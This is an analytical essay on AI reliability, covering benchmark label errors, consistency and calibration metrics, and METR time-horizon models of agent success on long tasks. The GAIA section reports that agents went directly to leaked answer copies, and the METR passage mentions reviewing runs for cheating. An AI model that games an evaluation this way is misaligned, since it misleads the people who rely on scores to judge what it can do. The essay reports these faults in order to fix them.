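Epoch AI also tested GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro itself, whereas Astra's 97.6% is OpenAI's own figure. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, along with their solutions. Memorisation probably doesn't explain the scores, however. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't, although Epoch AI found the difference was not statistically significant. Astra's 97.6% matches 40 of the 41 private problems in the corrected set. If OpenAI's figure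 covers that set, Astra missed at most one of the problems that Epoch AI withheld.

This comparison is between model generations, so it does not isolate the effect of scaling. Tools and inference compute also matter on this test, since Epoch AI's set-up lets a model run Python code and use up to a million tokens per problem. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that a model's failures on difficult work are permanent. It is much weaker evidence about the last nines of reliability, because one failure in 41 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate from about 0.1% to 13%.

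A model that scores high on one test can score much lower on another. ARC-AGI is a series of abstract puzzle tests of increasing difficulty, and the best models of early 2025 solved only a few percent of the second version. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports verified scores for that model of 97.5% on the first version, 90.4% on the second and 30.2% on the third. The third version was run at a lower reasoning effort, but that setting lowered the score on the second version by only about two points. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra misses more than a quarter of these computer tasks, compared with about one research problem in 41.

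### Problems that no run solves

Repeated runs can show whether a model fails because it lacks ability or because it is inconsistent. Epoch AI found clear inconsistency in GPT-5 on fairly hard math competition problems. The model was right more than two thirds of the time, and it solved every problem at least once in four attempts.

FrontierMath's easier tiers, 1 to 3, gave a different result. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in these tiers.

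| Attempts per problem | Solved at least once | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 points |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 points |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 points |

Each doubling added less than the one before, which suggested a limit below 50%. The researcher then gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten randomly chosen unsolved problems, and it solved none of them. Across all the runs Epoch AI had on record, the models had together solved 165 of the 290 problems (57%), and the researcher guessed that endless repetition would not raise this above 70%.

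That guess allowed for errors in 10% of the problems, well above the 2% in which Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors. But in the 2026 audit, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in these tiers and removed five, together 43% of the original 300. Some of the 125 problems that no model had solved may have had a wrong answer in the answer key. Repeated runs cannot reveal this, because a model fails a question with a wrong answer key just as consistently as it fails one beyond its ability.

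### Wrong answer keys hide the last nines

A small share of wrong labels is enough to make a high score uninformative. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong and a correct answer never matches a wrong label. A model that is truly right 99% of the time then scores 94.1%, and one that is right 99.9% of the time scores 94.9%. The second model makes a tenth as many mistakes, but on a 300-question test their scores would differ by fewer than three questions on average.

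Researchers often call a benchmark saturated once scores reach 90% to 95%, blame the remaining failures on bad labels, and move on to a harder test. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked whether this is justified. They gave several leading models the same questions from fifteen older benchmarks, including school mathematics, logic puzzles and reading comprehension, and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected the benchmark's answer if only that was wrong, and removed the question if it was ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. They call the results platinum benchmarks, on which a score of 100% should be possible.

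Many of the models' apparent errors were due to faults in the tests. On SVAMP, a set of elementary word problems, the average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3 after cleaning. On GSM8K, a set of slightly harder ones, it fell from 10.1 to 5.2. But on a high-school mathematics test, 95% of the original errors were genuine.

Vendrow and colleagues found that almost every model still made mistakes on almost every benchmark. The best performer, OpenAI's o1 at its highest effort, made 13 errors on the 2,752 cleaned text questions, a failure rate of about 0.5%. It made no errors on ten of the fourteen text benchmarks. In one question, someone without a spoon stirs coffee with a pen and regrets doing so because "it got full of ink". Most models incorrectly identified "it" as the pen instead of the coffee.

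Some of the remaining errors followed a pattern. When asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first event in over 85% of cases, sometimes after working out the correct order. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up answers that were already whole numbers. For example, it divided 4,422 students by six seats per bus, got exactly 737, and then rounded up to 738 on the grounds that a school can't hire part of a bus. It made this mistake on 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number. Majority voting would not help with the event-order errors, because the wrong answer is the usual one, but it should remove most of the rounding errors.

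The study also includes a comparison that comes close to isolating the effect of model size. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters had an average error rate of 1.9% across the text categories, compared with 4.0% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Increasing the size nearly sixfold roughly halved the errors, even on easy questions, but did not eliminate them.

These models date from January 2025 or earlier, so the error rates are out of date. The cleaning method also misses a wrong answer key if every model happens to agree with it. Experts can also introduce errors when they correct a benchmark. Vendrow and colleagues compared 100 of their questions with another team's revision and disagreed on one, where a human expert had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

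### Faulty tasks and leaked answers in agent tests

Tests of agents have more parts that can go wrong. τ-bench, the customer-service test that introduced pass^k, includes 50 tasks for an imaginary airline. Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cuadron and colleagues that found faulty answer keys or ambiguous instructions in 24 of these tasks. Rabanser's team therefore used only the other 26, and accuracy was significantly higher on those than on all 50.

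Their measures of confidence also improved. A wrong answer key makes an agent look overconfident when it completes a task correctly and reports high confidence. Consistency did not generally improve, possibly because a wrong key can make a good agent fail on every run, and a task that always fails counts as perfectly consistent.

GAIA, the test for general assistants, had the opposite problem, because agents could find the answers. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website for the study by Rabanser and colleagues, lists three ways this could happen. Each task's description file also contained its solution, folder names identified the benchmark, and copies of the answers were online. The researchers found many cases in which an agent went straight to one of those copies. They also found that every task with a spreadsheet had failed because of a missing software component. The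 final study fixes all of these problems, some of which had inflated scores while others had lowered them.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues borrowed their approach from safety-critical engineering and divided reliability into four dimensions. Earlier sections introduced one of their twelve measures, outcome consistency. The table gives all twelve, each scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

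| Dimension | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| | Choice of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps to edit to turn one run into another |
| | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation of cost, time and so on, divided by the mean |
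| Robustness | Faults, environment and wording (three measures) | Accuracy under the changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
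| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no rule broken |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the violations |

Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish successes from failures. Its discrimination score is therefore 0.5, no better than chance.

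The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency is the equally weighted average of outcome, path (the two measures of actions combined) and resources. Robustness is the average of its three measures, and predictability is the Brier score alone. The researchers leave safety out because an average could hide a rare disaster. The separate safety score also needs careful reading, since one agent in the tracker scores 0.97 even though it broke a rule on 6% of tasks and its violations were, on average, about half as severe as the scale allows.

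The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted 165 GAIA tasks and the 26 τ-bench tasks five times. They then reworded each instruction in five ways, made tool calls fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats and field names. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether the agent had broken any rules, and its judgments can also be wrong.

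### A correction to the consistency score

An earlier version of the study used a different formula for outcome consistency, which outside readers noticed was wrong. The score was 1 minus the ratio of the variance of a task's results to the largest variance possible at the same success rate. But the formula used the small-sample version of the variance, which is larger by a factor of K / (K − 1) for K runs. With five runs, the ratio was 1.25 for any task with mixed results. The software replaced the resulting negative score with zero, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five got the same score as one that succeeded three times out of five.

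Under the corrected formula, (2p − 1)², those two results score 0.36 and 0.04. The score describes only the runs that took place, and it is somewhat generous as an estimate of the agent's underlying consistency. If an agent's true success rate on a task is p, its expected score over K runs is

(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p) / K

An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but when we compute the score from five runs, it averages 0.2. This matters little when we compare agents that have all done five runs.

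### Consistency, rewording and confidence

Rabanser and colleagues found that outcome consistency was generally low, meaning that agents that could solve a task often failed it on repeated runs. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Their computing use also varied widely between runs, especially on GAIA.

These differences between runs persisted even though the researchers set the temperature to zero where they could. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next token, and it is the main source of randomness. At zero, the remaining variation comes from sources such as rounding differences that depend on how busy the server is. Reasoning models have no temperature setting, so they ran at the developers' defaults. Since many of the newer models are reasoning models, the study may understate how much consistency has improved over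 time.

Most agents handled broken tools and changed data formats well, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the request. In the Princeton tracker, the worst agent kept 76% of its normal accuracy after rewording and the best kept 96%. Rewording hurt performance more on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's airline tasks allow few valid actions, which limits the effect of a misreading, whereas a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead to an entirely different web search.

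Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and Claude models did best. On GAIA, Opus 4.7 was the only model that was consistently underconfident. On τ-bench, every model was severely overconfident, and only the newer Claude models showed a modest improvement.

Discrimination improved much less. It generally rose on τ-bench, but it stagnated on GAIA and fell in some of the newest models. Even on τ-bench, accepting only the highest-confidence answers worked no better for most models than picking answers at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest benefit. The most accurate agent in the tracker, at 80.0%, has a discrimination score of just 0.54, so its confidence is close to useless for choosing which results to check.

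Larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer, but smaller ones were often equally consistent or more so. "Larger" here means a higher product tier from the same developer, such as GPT-4 Turbo compared with GPT-4o mini, so other differences between the models could also matter. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they know more ways to solve a problem. A simpler explanation may account for part of the difference, because a weak model that fails a task on every run counts as consistent. The least accurate agent in the tracker, at 16.7%, has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than that of most agents that solve at least half the tasks.

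### Has reliability improved only a little?

The study's main conclusion is that 24 months of progress brought large gains in accuracy but only small gains in reliability. Its numbers partly support this. The table compares the agents with the lowest and highest overall reliability in the Princeton tracker. The last column gives the difference between them as a share of the distance to a perfect score.

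| | Lowest | Highest | Shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 74.6% | 70% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 | 58% |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.82 | 36% |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.84 | 72% |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.94 | 25% |

Reliability rose from 0.69 to 0.87, so the better agent has less than half the shortfall of the worse one. By this measure the gain is not small, though it is still less than the gain in accuracy, which rose from 16.7% to 74.6%. The reliability gain looks small next to the accuracy gain on a graph because reliability started much closer to its maximum.

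However, about three quarters of the rise in the average comes from predictability, and much of that could be a by-product of accuracy. For example, if an agent reports 80% confidence on every task and its accuracy rises from 16.7% to 74.6%, its Brier score rises from 0.46 to 0.81 and its calibration score from 0.37 to 0.95, although it is no better at predicting which tasks it will fail. A weak agent that always reported its true success rate of 16.7% would have a Brier score of 0.86, which is higher than that of the most reliable agent in the tracker.

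The predictability score therefore depends heavily on accuracy when agents are overconfident, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of accuracy. Their conclusion is better supported without predictability, because consistency and robustness improved much less than accuracy between these two agents. Robustness, however, had little room to improve. Over time, reliability rose moderately on τ-bench but barely at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

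This evidence covers successive model generations and product tiers from three companies, each tested with one set of tools per benchmark. With only 26 tasks on τ-bench, a single task changes accuracy by almost four points.

### Whether accuracy makes reliability redundant

One objection is that a sufficiently accurate model has to be reliable. If it succeeds on every run of every task, then p is always 1 and so is outcome consistency. Even below 100% accuracy, an agent with average accuracy a cannot have an outcome consistency below (2a − 1)², because (2p − 1)² is convex. That minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.64 at 90%, 0.96 at 99% and 0.996 at 99.9%. A deployer who knows that a model is right 99% of the time therefore learns almost nothing more from this score.

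Rabanser and colleagues accept that the objection is right for a perfect model but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They point out that two models with the same accuracy can still differ in ways that matter, like the steady and erratic models described earlier. The tracker supports this with three agents that have accuracies between 49.9% and 52.8% but overall reliability scores of 0.80, 0.77 and 0.73. The agent scoring 0.80 keeps 96% of its accuracy when the researchers reword the request, while the one scoring 0.73 keeps 76%.

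They add that this situation will probably last, because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. This part of the reply is weaker, because a company that uses a model to process refunds doesn't give it harder refunds every year. The model's accuracy on that job could approach 100% even while scores on new benchmarks stay low.

Some of the other measures remain useful even then. High accuracy on one wording of a request does not guarantee high accuracy on another. Discrimination can also be poor at any accuracy below 100%. Suppose a model handles 10,000 requests and gets 100 wrong. If staff check the 1,000 answers with the lowest confidence, perfect discrimination would let them find all 100 errors, but confidence scores no better than chance would lead them to only about ten. At high accuracy, a deployer therefore learns more from discrimination than from outcome consistency.

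A second objection is that reliability is not always desirable. Someone who uses a model for brainstorming doesn't want the same ideas every time. Rabanser and colleagues agree and advise users to leave out any measure that conflicts with their purpose.

### Larger models and easy questions

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) is the best-known source for the claim that scaling can make reliability worse. The researchers found that larger models, and models trained more to follow instructions, still failed on some easy items. These models also declined fewer questions, so they gave wrong answers where earlier ones had given none.

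Later evidence only partly supports the first finding. Using cleaned tests, Vendrow and colleagues showed that models from 2024 and early 2025 failed on elementary questions. But the models regarded as more capable generally made fewer of these errors, and the larger Llama 3.1 made about half as many as the smaller one.

Newer models do not consistently repeat the second pattern. In the Artificial Analysis results on factual questions, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to answer far more often than their predecessors, while Claude Fable 5.1 declined much less often than the less accurate Claude Opus 4.7. Since the rate can rise or fall this much between releases, it probably depends more on how developers train and reward their models than on model size.

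## How success falls as tasks get longer

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates how a model's success rate changes with task length, whereas most benchmarks combine short and long tasks in one score. It uses this to calculate the longest task a model can complete 50% of the time, and the much shorter one it can complete 80% of the time. METR compares successive model generations, so its results do not isolate the effect of scaling.

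### How METR estimates a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. This is the task's length. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.
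2. An agent attempts each task six times. Software scores the results, and people review runs in which the agent may have cheated.
3. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

If t is the task's length and T₅₀ the 50% horizon, the curve is

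chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / T₅₀)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls. The horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent works, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

| Model | Version of the test | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon as a share of 50% horizon |
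|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Original | 59 min | 15 min | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 9% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 1.1 | At least 16 h | 3 h 06 min | At most 19% |

A model with a 50% horizon of two hours can succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others. METR found that GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that were between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had an even chance on every task, it would have solved only about 2% of them on all six runs. So near its horizon, GPT-5 was closer to the steady model from the first section than to the erratic one, and retrying would have helped on only some of the tasks it failed.

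### LeCun's argument that errors multiply

The AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in 2023 that long outputs should be expected to fail. If each token has an independent probability e of being wrong, then n tokens are all correct with probability (1 − e)^n. This is the p^n formula for long tasks, with tokens as the steps. At one error per thousand tokens, an output of 10,000 tokens would be error-free about once in 22,000 attempts. Current models regularly write working programs of that length, so at least one assumption must be wrong.

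Models can correct some of their own mistakes. An agent that writes a faulty line of code can run the program, read the error message and fix the line. If it repairs nine out of ten mistakes this way, it can complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate. But success still falls exponentially with length, because the unrepaired mistakes accumulate as before.

Another reply is that most tokens hardly matter. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, build on their earlier estimate that only 5–10% of tokens are "key", meaning that they depend on distant context. The rest, such as the end of a common phrase, are nearly certain. With k key tokens, the formula becomes

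P(correct) = (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

where e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non is the much lower rate on the others. Everything then depends on how k grows with the length of the output. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) works through several possibilities. The table gives an example with 90 key tokens in the first 1,000, a 1% error rate on each, and no errors elsewhere.

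| How the number of key tokens grows | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 40% | 0.01% | Practically 0 |
| With the square root of length | 40% | 6% | 0.01% |
| With the logarithm of length | 40% | 30% | 22% |
| Not at all after 1,000 tokens | 40% | 40% | 40% |

We can't tell from the 5–10% estimate which row is right. If the share stays at 9% however long the output gets, k grows in proportion to n and LeCun's conclusion still holds, but with a lower error rate. The reply works only if long outputs contain proportionally fewer key decisions than short ones. That is plausible for a long report that elaborates a few claims, but less so for a long program in which each function requires new decisions. Arbuzov and colleagues accept that reliability is still hard to achieve when the number of difficult decisions grows with the task.

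They add that failures within one kind of work tend to repeat, so a deployer can find the common ones and fix each with a suitable tool, such as a calculator for arithmetic. In one example, two error types account for 86% of failures on a programming test. However, one of these, AssertionError, is the message Python prints when a program fails a check, so it gives little information about what the model did wrong. They also assume that the number of distinct failure types grows slowly. They estimate that finding five more types takes roughly 15 times as many observed failures, so rare errors are hard to find.

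*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) proposes that small inaccuracies build up in a model's attention mechanism, which combines information from different parts of the text. The model gives a wrong token only when their sum passes a threshold, so the error rate per token is not fixed. The paper's formula has two parameters, a basic noise rate and the number of plausible wrong tokens. With some exceptions, it closely matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1 on a range of tasks such as arithmetic. These tasks were all repetitive, so the formula may explain running sums better than it explains an agent's work on a varied project.

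### Ord's half-life model

The philosopher Toby Ord applied the idea of compounding errors to METR's data in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He measured length in human working time instead of tokens and assumed a constant hazard rate. This means that an agent that has made no fatal mistake so far is always equally likely to make one in the next minute of work. The chance of success is then

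S(t) = 0.5^(t / T₅₀)

The 50% horizon is the agent's half-life, as with a radioactive atom. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes a day's work half the time completes two days' work a quarter of the time. The horizon for any success rate p is T₅₀ × ln(p) / ln(0.5), which gives

| Success required | Horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
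| 80% | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.15 |
| 99% | 1/69 |
| 99.9% | 1/693 |

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, although it has one adjustable number instead of two. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them can fail the whole task, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the curve predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, reasonably close to METR's figure of 15 minutes.

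Human performance did not fit a constant hazard rate. People completed about half of METR's tasks at a length of 1.5 hours and still more than 20% at 12 hours. Ord writes that a constant hazard rate would give 6.25% at 12 hours, but he halves the success rate each time the length doubles, when under his own rule he should square it. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so the correct prediction is about 0.4%, and the gap between it and human performance is much larger than he reports. He suggests that people might be better at fixing earlier mistakes, or that the data combined people of different ability.

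### Falling hazard rates

Claude Opus 4.5's results fit the half-life model poorly. Under that model, its 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27 minutes. For 27-minute tasks, the half-life model predicts a failure rate of 6%, less than a third of METR's 20%.

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use for parts that wear out or fail early:

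S(t) = e^(−(t / λ)^k)

Here λ sets the overall length scale and k the shape. If k is 1, the hazard rate is constant and we get the half-life model. If k is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every AI model. It was about 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and 0.37 for people. At k = 0.6, the hazard rate an hour into a task is 60% lower than after six minutes. The human value also predicts 22% success at 12 hours, which explains the result that had puzzled Ord.

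This persuaded Ord to give up the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). The next table shows what the change means for a model with Opus 4.5's 50% horizon.

| Task length | Success with a constant hazard rate | Success with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 min | 99% | 94% |
| 27 min | 94% | 85% |
| 4 h 49 min | 50% | 50% |
| 24 h | 3% | 16% |

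A falling hazard rate makes agents look better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts, but worse on short ones, where deployers are most likely to expect near-perfect work. On five-minute tasks, the failure rate is about five times what that model predicts.

Even k = 0.6 does not fully account for Opus 4.5, since a Weibull curve needs k = 0.48 to pass through both of METR's figures. Yet Hamilton's fit to all the results gave Opus 4.5 a k similar to other models', which Ord found puzzling. The mismatch may arise partly because METR took the 27-minute figure from its logistic curve rather than directly counting successes on 27-minute tasks. Results for a single model are also noisy.

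Hamilton interprets a k below 1 to mean that agents overcome problems and become less likely to fail as they work. METR's data can't show this, because they compare tasks of different lengths and don't record when in a run an agent went wrong. A mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of its tasks and 10 hours on the other half. It succeeds on 74% of 10-minute tasks, 47% of one-hour tasks and 44% of two-hour tasks. The hazard rate appears to fall sharply, although it is constant on each task. Near its horizon, GPT-5 solved a third of the tasks every time and another third never, which suggests that this kind of mixture is a large part of the explanation.

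Hamilton also reports that newer and more capable models have a longer λ but no consistently lower k. He describes this as a lack of correlation between k and model size, but his chart compares k with accuracy, and most of the models' developers do not publish their sizes, so the finding is about model generations. It suggests that progress has stretched the whole curve without changing its shape, though he warns that the estimates rest on limited data.

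### Open models on short and long tasks

Khanal and colleagues tested whether the same pattern appears outside METR's tasks. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, gave ten open models 396 tasks, divided equally among four lengths and three kinds of work, with three runs per task. The average success rate fell from 76% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52% on tasks of two hours or more. They also gave partial credit for finished subtasks:

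| Kind of work | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | 120 min or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Success at document processing hardly fell as tasks got longer. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length. So when a person would spend much of a task reading, the time they take is a poor guide to how many chances an agent has to go wrong.

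Khanal and colleagues conclude that reliability falls faster than independent errors would predict, but one of their examples shows the opposite when task length is measured in human time. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 76% of the shortest tasks. Khanal and colleagues treat tasks of 30 to 120 minutes as four times as long, so they predict a success rate of 33%, and they observe 22%. In human time, however, these tasks are at least six times as long as the shortest ones, and usually far longer. On tasks of two hours or more, which are at least 24 times as long, the half-life model's constant hazard rate predicts a success rate of at most 0.1%, but Qwen3 30B succeeded on 34%. This much slower decline agrees with Hamilton's result.

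The models' early failures help explain why. GLM-4.5 Air failed to finish even the first subtask in 1% of the shortest tasks and 25% of the longest. For DeepSeek V3, the share rose from 2% to 11%. The long tasks seem to have been harder from the start, since the first part would fail equally often in both if long tasks were just short tasks joined together. The test also capped the text an agent could take in over a run at 120,000 tokens, so some failures on long tasks may come from the cap.

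The more capable models' results also varied more on long tasks, which the paper treats as a sign of capability. Most of this effect arises because the variance of a pass-or-fail score is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, and this rises as success falls from 93% towards 50%. For DeepSeek V3, the fall from 93.3% to 83.2% would by itself multiply the variance by about 2.2, close to the 2.5 the paper reports. Deployers should therefore not prefer a model because its results vary more, although the paper recommends doing so.

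In some runs, the agent stopped making coherent progress, which Khanal and colleagues call a meltdown. They detect meltdowns by a sudden rise in how randomly the agent switches between tools, and report rates of up to 19% among the strongest models. This measure would miss an agent that repeats one useless call, because its switching would not become more random. Giving agents a notepad for important observations did not help any of the ten models on long tasks and made some worse.

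### Whether the 80% horizon keeps up

Overall, METR's data show the 80% horizon growing about as fast as the 50% horizon. It would have grown more slowly if newer models had only become able to attempt longer tasks, while still making the same careless mistakes on short ones. In the original study, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213, with an uncertainty of about 40 days. Growth has since sped up. METR (2026) put the doubling time of the 50% horizon at 131 days for models since 2023. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time of the 80% horizon at 4.2 months, or about 128 days.

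Individual models follow the trend less closely. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold, but the 80% horizon less than doubled. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was then about seven times that of Opus 4.5, although the two figures come from different versions of the test.

Because horizons grow at a common rate, newer generations fail less often on tasks of a fixed length, including fairly short ones. With a constant hazard rate, doubling the horizon halves the failure rate on short tasks, so at 4.2 months per doubling, each extra nine of reliability takes about 14 months. With k = 0.6, doubling the horizon cuts those failures by a factor of only 1.5, and each nine takes about 23 months. Ord's 2025 paper gave two years per nine, using the half-life model and a slower doubling time of seven months. Faster horizon growth has therefore roughly offset the smaller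 improvement per doubling. These times apply only if both the growth trend and the shape of the curve hold.

The trend in METR's results also counts against a large permanent error rate, but it can't show whether there is a small one. If agents in every generation failed more than 20% of tasks at every length, they would have no 80% horizon. But if they always failed 1% of tasks, their 80% horizon would grow almost as fast as if they could eventually solve everything. The fitted curves for benchmark scores have the same limitation.

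Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 METR tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The 80% horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 both lie in this flat region, where a small difference in ability can produce a large difference in the horizon.

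Time horizons in other fields grow at varying rates. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but were growing at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software grew by only about 0.6 doublings a year. If the hazard rate is constant, that growth adds one nine of reliability every five and a half years, which is slower than the two or three nines in about five years that Karpathy recalled. The two figures may cover different years.

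### Why METR reports no 99% horizon

A deployer who can tolerate one failure in a hundred would like to know the 99% horizon. METR does not publish one, because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, which are hard to design and hard to time on people. METR expects the true 99% horizon to follow a similar trend to the horizons it does publish, but this is an extrapolation from two success rates far below 99%.

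Faulty tasks would also distort the result, as wrong answer keys do on other benchmarks. If 2% of the tasks had a broken scorer, even a perfect agent would have no 99% horizon. A fitted logistic curve would still give one, because it always approaches 100% as tasks get shorter.

That number depends almost entirely on the curve. We can start from Opus 4.5's 50% horizon and extend three curves to 99%:

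| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life model | 93 min | 4 min |
| METR's type of curve, through both published horizons | 27 min | 7 seconds |
| Weibull curve, through both published horizons | 27 min | 2.5 seconds |

The last two agree at 50% and at 80% but differ by a factor of almost three at 99%. The gap was wider when Hamilton fitted each type of curve to all the data. Ord reports that the Weibull 99% horizon was then a twentieth of the logistic one, and concludes that horizons at this level are "deeply uncertain". The existing data cannot show which curve is better. The Weibull fitted better for seven AI models and the logistic for the other seven, and Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to tell the two curves apart where failures are very rare. A later section covers how many trials a deployer needs to demonstrate a given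 reliability.

Even the 50% horizon is uncertain for the strongest models. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving little evidence of its upper limit. METR warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable, and these include the estimate for Mythos Preview. Changing the tasks also changes the estimates. When METR introduced version 1.1 of the test, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

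The original test has very few tasks of some lengths. *How to game the METR plot* counts only six that take between two and four hours, most of them cybersecurity contests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of the six. Training a model on such contests could raise its horizon without making it better at other long tasks.

### Long tasks in real work

METR's tasks are also more forgiving than many jobs. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of differences from real work: software can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and few tasks punish mistakes. He argues that these problems affect the 80% figures as well as the 50% ones. The lack of punishment for mistakes probably matters most for work that tolerates none. An agent can often restore a file it wrongly deleted in a test before submitting its answer, but it may not be able to recover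 a payment sent to the wrong account.

Company data give a less flattering picture than METR's horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents completed its own research tasks without help:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents succeeded less than half the time even on tasks of two to four hours, although Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours on METR's test. These results are compatible because the systems and tasks differ, but deployers can't assume that a METR horizon will carry over to internal work. The kind of task mattered more than its length. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code for running models.

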